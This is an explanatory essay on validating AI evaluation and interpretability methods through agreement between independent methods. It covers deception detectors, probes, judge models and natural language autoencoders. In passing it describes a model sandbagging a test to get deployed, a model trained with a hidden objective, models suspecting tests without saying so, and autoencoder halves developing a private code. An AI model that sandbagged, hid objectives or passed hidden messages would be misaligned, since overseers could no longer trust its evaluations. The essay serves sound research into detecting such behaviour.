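# Agreement between methods as validation in AI evaluation and interpretability

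## The problem of validating a method when the right answer is unknown

Validating a measurement method means showing that its results depend on the property researchers want to measure, the target, and not on something else. This is routine when the right answers are known for a set of cases, because researchers can apply the method to those cases and count the errors. Researchers in AI evaluation and interpretability (the study of AI systems' inner workings) often have no such set. For example, they cannot look up whether a model is deceptive, or whether it has worked out a fact that it does not state. Instead, they usually compare the method with a second one and take agreement between the results as evidence for both methods.

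Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic questions to a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each question listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input, to separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. On logical structures absent from its training data the probe reached an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect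 separation.)

The model's answers suggest that it does not know which conclusions follow, but the probe's results suggest that it does. The answer key to the logic questions cannot settle the matter, because it lists which conclusions are valid, not what the model has worked out about them. The probe might also have learned something simpler than validity, such as word overlap. A baseline that uses only overlap gets an AUC of 0.76, and Villuri and colleagues can reject overlap as the full explanation only because they also tested the probe on 73 false conclusions made of virtually the same words as the true ones, where it still reached 0.90. That result leaves open whether a verdict that a classifier can extract from the model should count as something the model knows.

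### Why the answer is missing

Researchers can test a bathroom scale with objects of known weight, but they have no equivalent standard for testing a measure of deception. *Accuracy and consistency of weights provided by home bathroom scales* (Yorkin, Spaccarotella and colleagues, 2013), for example, checked 61 household scales against certified calibration weights of 10 to 110 kg.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why it is hard to label examples of strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To label a transcript, a researcher has to judge what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and the transcript alone doesn't establish either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays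 in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. The same doubt applies to a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. It also applies to a model that lies after a prompt has cast it as a liar, since the model may only be playing the part. Some prompts appear to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere.

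Even for capabilities, where a maths problem has a known answer, the answer key only supports a score on those problems. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers care little about any particular maths benchmark and much more about whether the system can do mathematics, which can't be measured directly the way height can. Agreement with an older benchmark isn't enough to validate a new one either. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that few existing benchmarks, if any, have passed this kind of validation themselves, so the older benchmark may be invalid too.

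Agreement between methods is appealing when the right answer is unknown. The argument for relying on it is old in the philosophy of science. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) calls a hypothesis robust when several techniques with independent background assumptions support it. If a cell structure shows up under different types of microscope, a quirk of one microscope is an unlikely cause. Stegenga accepts this argument but doubts that it applies often. Scientists find it hard to know whether their techniques are independent, several techniques can agree on something false, and techniques that bear on the same hypothesis usually disagree anyway. His example of disagreement is influenza, where clinical experience suggested transmission by contact while mathematical models suggested transmission through the air.

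### The kinds of method

A method is the complete procedure that turns observations of a model into a result, including its prompts, scoring rule and thresholds. Changing the prompt produces a different method, though the difference may be slight.

A *behavioural benchmark* is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the model is given a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased, but Desai and colleagues note that it might also do so merely because it reasons badly.

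A *judge model* is a language model that scores another model's outputs in place of a human rater, for instance by marking every false statement in a report. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) lists some known weaknesses of judge models, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and a preference for their own outputs. It also adds another weakness. When one AI agent reported another agent's mistake, the judge counted the report as a falsehood.

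*Self-report* means asking the model about itself, by questionnaire or with a direct question such as whether it has just lied. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with ratings of 2,500 responses to behavioural prompts and finds a gap between them.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before their final answer. In *chain-of-thought reading*, a person or a judge model checks this reasoning for signs of the target, such as a passage where the model decides to do badly on a test because a low score would get it deployed. Smith and colleagues considered the resulting labels sound for the models of 2025 but doubted that they would be a complete solution later.

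*Feature attribution* gives each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. If a model rates the review "not a good film" as negative, one would expect "not" to get a high number. The machine-learning literature often calls these techniques "post hoc explanation methods", but "feature attribution" is a safer name because the other can be confused with explanations that someone offers after two methods have disagreed.

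A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers that the network produces at each layer between input and output. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right, using examples where a user claims to believe that Bishkek is in Germany. The probe takes its activations from the model's reply, because a probe on the user's claim could succeed just by detecting that the claim is false. The same paper warns that accuracy on data resembling the training data cannot distinguish a probe that has learned the behaviour from one that has learned something correlated with it.

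*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another and records whether the output changes. For example, a model may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying the activations at one place in the network from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer to "Rome", that place carried information that decides the answer.

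A *circuit* is a small set of model components, with the connections between them, that a researcher claims is responsible for a behaviour. For example, a circuit for completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" might contain some components that detect the repeated name and others that copy the remaining name to the output. A circuit is therefore a claim, not a method. Different search procedures can return different circuits for the same behaviour, so the search procedure is part of the method.

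Access to a model's internals does not reveal the right answer. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish article for a doctor. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would be a bias, and no test on those data can distinguish the two.

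### Reliability and validity

Suppose a bathroom scale reads 3 kg too heavy. If a person who weighs 70 kg steps on it ten mornings in a row, it will show 73 kg every time. The scale is reliable, in that it repeats its own result, but that result is wrong, and taking more readings won't reveal the error.

A little algebra shows what repetition can and cannot catch. Write a method's result for model *i* as

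X_i = T_i + B_i + E_i

where T is the true value of the target, B is an error that recurs whenever the method meets that model, and E is an error that varies from run to run. If E is unrelated to the rest, the correlation between two runs over a set of models is

Var(T + B) / [Var(T + B) + Var(E)].

The numerator includes the variance of the recurring error as well as that of the target, so the error counts as signal. If all the models have the same T, B has a variance of 9 and E has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.9, even though every measured difference between the models is error. If instead B is the same for every model, like the 3 kg, it has no variance and does not affect the correlation.

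The disagreement over the logic questions came largely from a fault of this second kind. Before it answers, the model computes one score for YES and another for NO. Villuri and colleagues found that the difference between these scores already ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89, without a probe. But the whole distribution lay on the YES side of zero, by 4.6 standard deviations, and the model gives whichever answer scores higher. A single correction to the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The original answers were perfectly repeatable, and all of them stayed at YES even when the options were put in the other order, but they were no better than the heavy scale as a measure of how well the model could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

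A judge model can ignore irrelevant changes and still miss relevant ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a 2026 paper, tests seven judge models in four domains with edits that alter the property being judged and edits that don't. Judges that scored 0.945 on the paper's measure of invariance to irrelevant edits scored only 0.319 on its measure of response to relevant ones. A judge that gave everything the same mark would score even higher on invariance.

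Running a method again, then, differs from comparing it with another method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, from validity, which is shown by agreement between methods as different as possible. The paper treats independence as a matter of degree, and the degree varies widely in AI evaluations. Rerunning a benchmark with another random seed is close to pure repetition, rewording its prompts is slightly more independent, and comparing its scores with a probe on the activations is more independent still. Adding a second judge model with the same instructions looks like a comparison of methods but is closer to repetition. In the case of the misjudged teammate reports, the labels of three capable judges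 reproduced the error when the researchers scored them as they had scored the first judge, because the fault lay in the question that all the judges were given.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske were writing about psychological tests, which have the same difficulty, since nobody can look up a person's true sociability. They asked for evidence of two sorts. A test has *convergent validity* if different methods for the same target give strongly related results. It has *discriminant validity* if its results are less closely related to results for other targets. (Their multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations for checking both at once.)

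Kearns's example of two maths benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, shows why validation requires discrimination as well as convergence. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than average on one should tend to do so on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a geography quiz, the agreement between the two maths benchmarks is no evidence that they measure mathematical skill specifically. General ability or a knack for taking tests would produce the same pattern.

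Psychologists have discarded tests on this ground. Campbell and Fiske rearrange data that R. L. Thorndike published in 1936 on a test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used a different kind of task. The three subtests therefore did not measure a separate social ability.

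AI benchmarks show both failures. Desai and colleagues collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks for saturation or formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed weakly, and for refusal, safety detection and bias some of the correlations were near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not be correlated. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreeing about as well with each other as with benchmarks of their own kind. For the accuracy score on BBQ, the benchmark with Maria and John, the average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

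Some of the agreement was a *method effect*, meaning it came from how the measurements were made rather than from any concept. The researchers divided the benchmarks into those scored by a judge model and all others. Whether two benchmarks were in the same group predicted how closely they agreed (a coefficient of 0.53), but whether they shared a concept did not (−0.06).

### The decisions in order

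Someone comparing two methods without knowing the right answer has to make six decisions, and making an early one carelessly undermines the later ones.

1. Are the methods independent? That requires their errors to have separate causes. A shared fault, meaning one cause that pushes both methods towards the same wrong result, can produce excellent agreement, as it did among the three judges.

2. How much do they agree? The figure needs a comparison, because two benchmarks can correlate well through a common format or through general ability.

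3. Has anyone tested them on known cases? This is calibration, and researchers sometimes manufacture the cases by training a model to have the property (a "model organism"). Villuri and colleagues tried something weaker, a navigation task with paths too long for the model to follow in its head. The probe found almost nothing there (AUC 0.58), as it should, though strictly nobody can certify that there was nothing to find.

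4. Why do they disagree? A disagreement larger than the stated uncertainties allow is a discordance, and it needs a cause. Campbell and Fiske name three candidates: neither method measures the target, one of them does not, or the target is not a single thing. Their third is easy to forget. "Knows which conclusions follow" may cover both what a classifier can extract from the activations and what the model can express in its answers.

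5. What should the report contain if the discordance remains? Averaging "knows" and "does not know" gives a number that describes neither, and giving only the more convenient result hides the problem from whoever has to act on it.

6. Is the explanation of the disagreement acceptable? The misplaced cut-off is a good one because it could have failed elsewhere. It implied that accuracy should fall as the offset grows, and across 90 prompt set-ups on five models it did (a rank correlation of −0.93). Someone might have said instead that the model recognised the test and hid what it knew. That may be true of some models, but without a prediction of its own it would rescue any probe from any behavioural result.

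## Checking that two methods can go wrong separately

When nobody can look up the right answer, the case for believing two methods that agree is usually an argument from coincidence:

1. The methods give the same result.
2. If that result were false, the methods would be unlikely to agree on it.
3. So the result is probably true.

Anyone can check the first premise, that the methods agree, by comparing their results. But agreement can't establish the second premise, that the methods can go wrong separately. Two clocks that both show ten past four are good evidence of the time if their owner set them separately, but no better than one clock if he sets the second by the first every morning.

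The argument also leaves out two things that its conclusion depends on. First, however rare an agreement is, it is evidence for a result only if it is more likely when the result is true than when it is false. Second, the conclusion depends on how likely the result was to begin with. Suppose two positive results multiply the odds that a model has some property by 16. If there was an even chance that the model had the property, the probability rises to 94%. If only one model in a hundred has it, the probability rises to 14%, so most double positives are false alarms.

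### Perrin and Avogadro's number

The standard example comes from the French physicist Jean Perrin. In the early twentieth century, when some scientists still doubted that molecules existed, he set out to determine Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (a mole of water weighs about 18 grams).

In one experiment Perrin suspended tiny grains of gamboge, a plant resin, in water. Gravity pulls the grains down while collisions with water molecules knock them about, so they thin out with height as the atmosphere does. Perrin counted them under a microscope and found that their number roughly halved with every 30 micrometres. According to the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules,

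ln(n₀/n) = N m g h / (R T)

where n₀ and n are the numbers of grains at two levels a height h apart, m is the mass of a grain minus that of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. Perrin knew or could measure everything except N, which is Avogadro's number.

He collected thirteen values from different phenomena in his book *Atoms* (English translation 1916), including these:

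| Phenomenon | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Suspended grains: thinning with height | 6.83 |
| Suspended grains: distance wandered | 6.88 |
| Suspended grains: rotation | 6.5 |
| Suspended grains: diffusion | 6.9 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near the critical point | 7.5 |
| Blue of the sky (marked as doubtful) | 6.0 |
| Spectrum of a hot black body | 6.4 |
| Helium from radioactive decay | 6.4 |

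*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought that such agreement would be a miracle if matter were not made of molecules.

The numbers agree less closely than this suggests, and the ones that agree best are not the most accurate. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³. The four values from suspended grains are within 6% of one another, but all are 8% to 15% too high. All four calculations use the radius of the grains, so underestimating the radius would raise every value. Whether or not that was the cause, the table is much better evidence that a mole contains six or seven times 10²³ molecules than it is for any particular second digit.

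Bas van Fraassen objected to Salmon's kind of reading in *The Perils of Perrin, in the Hands of Philosophers* (2009). To get from a count of grains to Avogadro's number, Perrin had to use the kinetic theory, which already assumes that molecules exist. On van Fraassen's account, Perrin grounded the theory empirically by showing that experiments can determine the values of its quantities and that different experiments agree on those values. A good theory has to meet this requirement, but van Fraassen denies that meeting it proves that the theory's unobservable objects are real.

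He is right that the methods shared an assumption, the kinetic theory. But if that theory had been badly wrong, there is no obvious reason why measurements of resin grains and of the blue of the sky should have given similar numbers. The results would probably have differed widely, so their agreement did test the assumption.

Other shared assumptions make the methods agree when they fail. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, imagines two particle detectors that use different technologies but rely on the same shielding to keep out background radiation. If some radiation gets through, it sets off both detectors together, and they agree about a particle that was never there. Staley proposes keeping the particles away and counting how often the detectors still fire together. This is Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validation, which Staley thinks philosophers have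 neglected in favour of agreement.

### What makes methods independent

Two methods can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories and still both be wrong. Stegenga and Menon call this kind of difference ontic independence. Their example is the mesosome, a structure that biologists in the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found inside bacteria. It appeared in samples prepared in several ways, under both electron and light microscopes, and one researcher also reported it in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes and tested them. New ways of preparing bacteria later helped change scientists' minds, and most now consider the mesosome an artefact.

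Stegenga and Menon argue that the argument from coincidence needs probabilistic independence. Let H be the hypothesis, and E₁ and E₂ the two results. The condition is that

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and that the same holds if H is false. In other words, for someone who already knew whether H was true, learning one result would not change the probability of the other. Each result has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Under this condition the ratios multiply, so every further supporting result strengthens the case. Ontic independence doesn't guarantee this, and Stegenga and Menon show that evidence from quite different sources can support a hypothesis less when combined than one of the sources does alone. Nor do the methods need to have nothing in common. Two microscopes can both depend on wave optics without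 harm, because nobody seriously doubts wave optics.

In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016) argue that two methods can go wrong separately when they share no systematic errors, which researchers can investigate by studying how each method produces its data. In their brain imaging example, functional MRI tracks the oxygen in the blood and MEG tracks the tiny currents that neurons produce. If both show activity in the same area, a quirk of blood flow is unlikely to be the cause. But if researchers use both methods to decide what the area is for, they rely on the same hypotheses about which functions sit where. Whether two methods are independent therefore depends on what researchers use them to establish.

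Stegenga doubts that scientists can tell whether their techniques are independent. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that scientists can settle the question case by case from what they know of their instruments. This reply is convincing for brain scanners but weaker for a judge model and a linear probe, because researchers seldom know why either makes its mistakes.

Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) proposes a different approach, in which a new method adds support if it can eliminate a rival explanation of the results so far. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, illustrates this with Brownian motion, the jiggling that Robert Brown observed in pollen granules in water in 1827. One explanation was that water molecules were hitting the granules, and another was that pollen has a sexual drive. More observations of pollen could not decide between them,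 but seeing the same motion in inorganic material could, because the molecular explanation predicts it there and the other predicts its absence.

This account is the most practical one for designing a comparison. A researcher can't realistically prove that two methods share no errors, but can name a rival explanation and look for a test that would come out differently if it were true. Villuri and colleagues did this when they ruled out word overlap as the full explanation of their probe's results. The weakness of this approach is that it can only rule out explanations somebody has thought of.

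Harris accepts Schupbach's account for cases like Brownian motion but denies that it works for many scientific models. For example, two climate simulations might represent clouds in incompatible ways and both put the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide above 2 °C. The real climate cannot by itself explain what a simulation produces, so the explanation of their agreement has to add that both simulations are adequate for the purpose, and not by luck. A scientist who thinks that at most one treatment of clouds can be adequate must reject this explanation. One who thinks the difference doesn't matter expects the same output from both, so the second simulation cannot eliminate any rival explanation. Harris concludes that someone who is unsure which of these views is right faces the same problem.

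That last step seems too quick. A scientist may be unsure whether both simulations are adequate or the first result came from how that simulation treated clouds. A matching result from the second simulation makes it more likely that both are adequate. But it does so partly by making it more likely that the treatment of clouds made no difference, in which case the second simulation was close to a repeat of the first.

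Harris also shows that agreement can be evidence without any explanation of this kind. For example, an investigator may know that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not which one. If everyone in the room separately names the same suspect, then the real witness has named him too, even if all the others were guessing. Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, goes further and argues that agreement among models supports a hypothesis by the same rule as agreement among experiments, because the laws of probability apply equally to both. Cases differ in how the errors are correlated. In AI work, the dispute matters most for interpretability methods that replace part of a network with a simplified imitation and study the imitation, since two such methods may agree even though their imitations rest on incompatible assumptions.

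### What a shared fault does to the odds

Suppose each method detects a property in 80% of the models that have it and falsely reports it in 20% of those that don't. One positive result multiplies the odds that a model has the property by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and two independent positives multiply them by 4 × 4 = 16.

Now add a 10% chance of a shared fault that makes every method positive, whatever the truth. Write f for the chance of the fault, s for the detection rate and a for the rate of false alarms. There are two ways for *n* methods to be unanimously positive. Either the fault is present, or it is absent and each method came out positive by itself. The odds are therefore multiplied by

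[f + (1 − f)sⁿ] / [f + (1 − f)aⁿ].

For two methods this is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.676/0.136, or about 5.0.

| Unanimous positives | Odds multiplied by, if independent | Odds multiplied by, with a 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 |

The third method adds almost nothing, and the fourth weakens the case, because the methods sometimes miss the property. Ten methods that each miss it 20% of the time would all detect it in only 11% of the models that have it. Ten positives in a row are therefore surprising even if the property is present, and the shared fault explains them better than the property does. If the property initially has an even chance of being present, the probability of the fault rises from 10% to 25% after two positives, 35% after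 four and 67% after ten. If the methods never missed, the multiplier would keep rising towards 10 (1/f) as more were added.

A dissenting result can therefore strengthen the evidence. Three positives and one negative multiply the odds by 16, compared with 4.6 for four positives, because a single negative proves that the fault is absent. Real faults, however, rarely guarantee a positive result from every method, and a fault that only made positives more likely could still be present despite a dissent. Even so, we should be suspicious when methods agree more often than their error rates allow.

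Dethier gives a more general formula that works whatever form the fault takes. It multiplies the separate likelihood ratios together, then multiplies the product by a correction, which is how strongly the two results are correlated when the hypothesis is true divided by how strongly they are correlated when it is false. In the example, a single positive has a likelihood ratio of 2.9 once the fault is taken into account, and two independent positives would have a combined ratio of 8.6. But when the property is absent, double positives occur 1.7 times as often as they would if the two results were independent, whereas when it is present they occur hardly more often than that baseline. The correction is 0.58, which reduces the combined ratio to 5.0. The formula also implies that if two methods tended to raise false alarms on different models, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement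 between independent methods.

These results depend heavily on the chance of the fault, which researchers usually don't know. If it were 1%, the multiplier would peak at about 36, with four methods. Researchers can sometimes estimate shared errors from cases whose right answer is known. Without such cases, they can at least look for the likely causes of shared errors.

### Shared faults in AI work

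A person who plans to treat two methods as separate evidence should ask the following about them.

- **Do they use the same prompts?** A judge model and a probe that work from one set of transcripts will share whatever is peculiar about that set. If all the deceptive transcripts happen to be longer than the honest ones, both methods may respond to length. Someone should write new prompts for one of the methods, ideally without having seen the old ones.

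- **Do they use the same contrast pairs?** A contrast pair is two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the target. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needed directions in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, that would represent being tested. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt that stated it was undergoing testing and on a matched control prompt. If a testing prompt of this kind also sounded more formal, the direction would include formality, and so would a probe that someone trained on the same pair.

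- **Do they use the same judge model?** A change of judge is not enough if the new one gets the same faulty instructions, as with the misjudged teammate reports. Models from one developer may also share habits. In the work on Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether claims were true and Opus 4.6 itself graded reports from an audit. A sample graded by people, or by an unrelated model with separately written instructions, is a better comparison.

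- **Do they make the same linear assumption?** Linear probes treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations. So do steering vectors, which researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few directions from a learned dictionary. If a model represents the target in some other way, all three may settle on the same correlate of it. A behavioural test does not depend on the assumption.

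- **Do their training data overlap?** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss earlier audits of a model with a hidden objective, which had come from training on invented documents. Auditors with a sparse autoencoder succeeded when its training data included those documents and failed otherwise. The autoencoder may have worked as an elaborate way of searching the documents, in which case its agreement with an ordinary search of them would be the same evidence twice.

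- **Did anyone tune one method until it matched the other?** To calibrate the grader of their own audits, two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's rubric until it matched their marks. They then froze it. This is a sensible way to build a grader, but the match on those 22 reports is a product of the tuning, and only fresh reports can test it. (Geologists face the same problem when they adjust one dating method to agree with another.)

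### Natural language autoencoders

Tuning goes furthest when two systems learn together and agreement is their only objective, as in a natural language autoencoder. This consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short English description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation. Both are trained to reduce the squared distance between this activation and the original, the reconstructor by regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

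The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

The objective does not require the text to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore first train both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that leads up to each activation. They then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from the style of these summaries. This keeps the descriptions readable but does not make them accurate.

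*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the score would hardly change if one deleted the part about softening bad news, or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The second premise of the argument from coincidence then fails, because the original and the reconstruction would match about as well if the explanation were false.

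There is evidence that this happens in practice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took a publicly released autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced specific claims in its descriptions with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound because the technique has low sensitivity, but the descriptions as a whole reconstructed the activations well (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance), so reconstruction depended mostly on their general gist.

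Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find some connection with truth. Deleting a true claim about the input text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting a false claim on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to closeness of subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. More training does not seem to make the explanations more accurate either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026), which studied other models, found that the standard training added more and more unsupported details even as the explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behavior.

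The verbaliser and reconstructor can also develop a private code. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on activations from stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so that every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser came to use false wording that the reconstructor relied on, as if the verbaliser always wrote "mirror" for a lamp and the reconstructor had learned to decode "mirror" as "lamp". Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had never been trained on this verbaliser's output. The share of coded claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, which they would not have done if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

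Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. This test works well for codes that depend on odd phrasing, but it might miss a code made of ordinary false statements, because a faithful translation preserves them. Dingeto's codes appeared in a toy setting, so they do not show that the Claude autoencoders have such codes, but swapping the reconstructor would test for them more directly.

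Even a fresh reconstructor only tests whether a description identifies an activation. Šekrst and Geld want evidence about what the activation does, from a check that the verbaliser could not have been trained to pass. Their standard is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The analysis suggested that the model first arrived at "Texas" and then at "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer should not have changed in that way, and nothing used to produce the explanation had been trained to pass this test.

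Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report agreement with a sparse autoencoder, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A sparse autoencoder is trained separately, so it cannot share a private code with the verbaliser. But both are trained to reconstruct activations, which doesn't require either to get the activations' role right.

The researchers' most important claim is that their method reveals when Claude Opus 4.6 suspects a test without saying so. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so they compared test transcripts with real use, steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The measure generally moved as they predicted. Šekrst and Geld object that it would have moved the same way if the state it measures merely registered artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark. The researchers had partly anticipated this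 by including real conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards, which can resemble safety tests. The measure stayed low on these conversations, so harmful content is an unlikely explanation, but the format of a benchmark remains a possible one. Testing the method on real requests that happen to look like benchmark questions would show whether the measure tracks suspicion or format.

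Šekrst and Geld suggest a check that takes less work and uses the autoencoder itself. A researcher changes the doubtful clause, passes the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and steers the original model with the difference between the two activations. If the activations are the same, the score never supported the clause. If they differ, the researcher can use the clause to predict how the model's behaviour should change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done something similar. They prompted the model for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even number. After they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often.

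The steering vector in this check comes from the reconstructor, so the check is not wholly independent of the training. But the behaviour comes from the original model, which the training did not change. Šekrst and Geld accept that the result shows a causal link between the state and the choice of number, but they doubt that it shows a belief about rewards, because the vector might work like an added instruction. They would let researchers use unchecked descriptions as leads if they also report the known rate of false claims. For a safety audit, they would require a claim about what a state does to pass an intervention test before it enters the record.

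## Measuring agreement against the right baseline

An agreement score means little without an estimate of how high it would be if neither method measured the target. Two methods can agree because both return the same verdict for almost every item, respond to a shared format, or track a model's general capability. Each explanation predicts some agreement, and only agreement above that level is evidence against that explanation.

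The right statistic depends on what the methods produce and what people will do with the results.

| The methods produce | Statistic | Baseline | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdicts | Cohen's kappa | 0 if the verdicts are unrelated | How rare one of the verdicts is |
| Lists of components | Number shared | Size of one list × size of the other ÷ number of components | A common preference for certain layers |
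| Scores, used to rank models | Correlation | 0 if the scores are unrelated | Constant offsets, differences of scale |
| Scores, used with a cut-off | Mean and spread of the differences | The largest difference that the user can tolerate | Which method is wrong |

### Verdicts that agree by chance

Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 transcripts according to whether the model was honest, and each labels 90% of them "yes". If their labels were statistically independent, both would be "yes" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the transcripts and both would be "no" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The classifiers would agree on 82% of the transcripts even if neither could distinguish honest ones from dishonest ones.

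Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed proportion of agreement and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each classifier says "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for anything worse. If the two classifiers agree on 90% of the transcripts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44. The counts show why it is so much lower than 90%:

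| | B says "yes" | B says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "yes" | 850 | 50 |
| A says "no" | 50 | 50 |

At least one classifier flagged the model as dishonest in 150 transcripts, but the classifiers agreed on only 50 of those. The 850 easy cases, which no classifier flagged, are irrelevant to anyone who wants to find dishonesty.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it changes with the mix of cases even when the methods' accuracy doesn't. Suppose two methods each give the right verdict 95% of the time, on both honest and dishonest transcripts, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of transcripts. Kappa is 0.81 if half the transcripts are dishonest, but 0.45 if only 5% are. A kappa from a balanced test set therefore can't be compared with one from ordinary use, where the behaviour is usually rare (classifiers that read a model's chain of thought often have this problem). Researchers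 should also publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate the other statistics.

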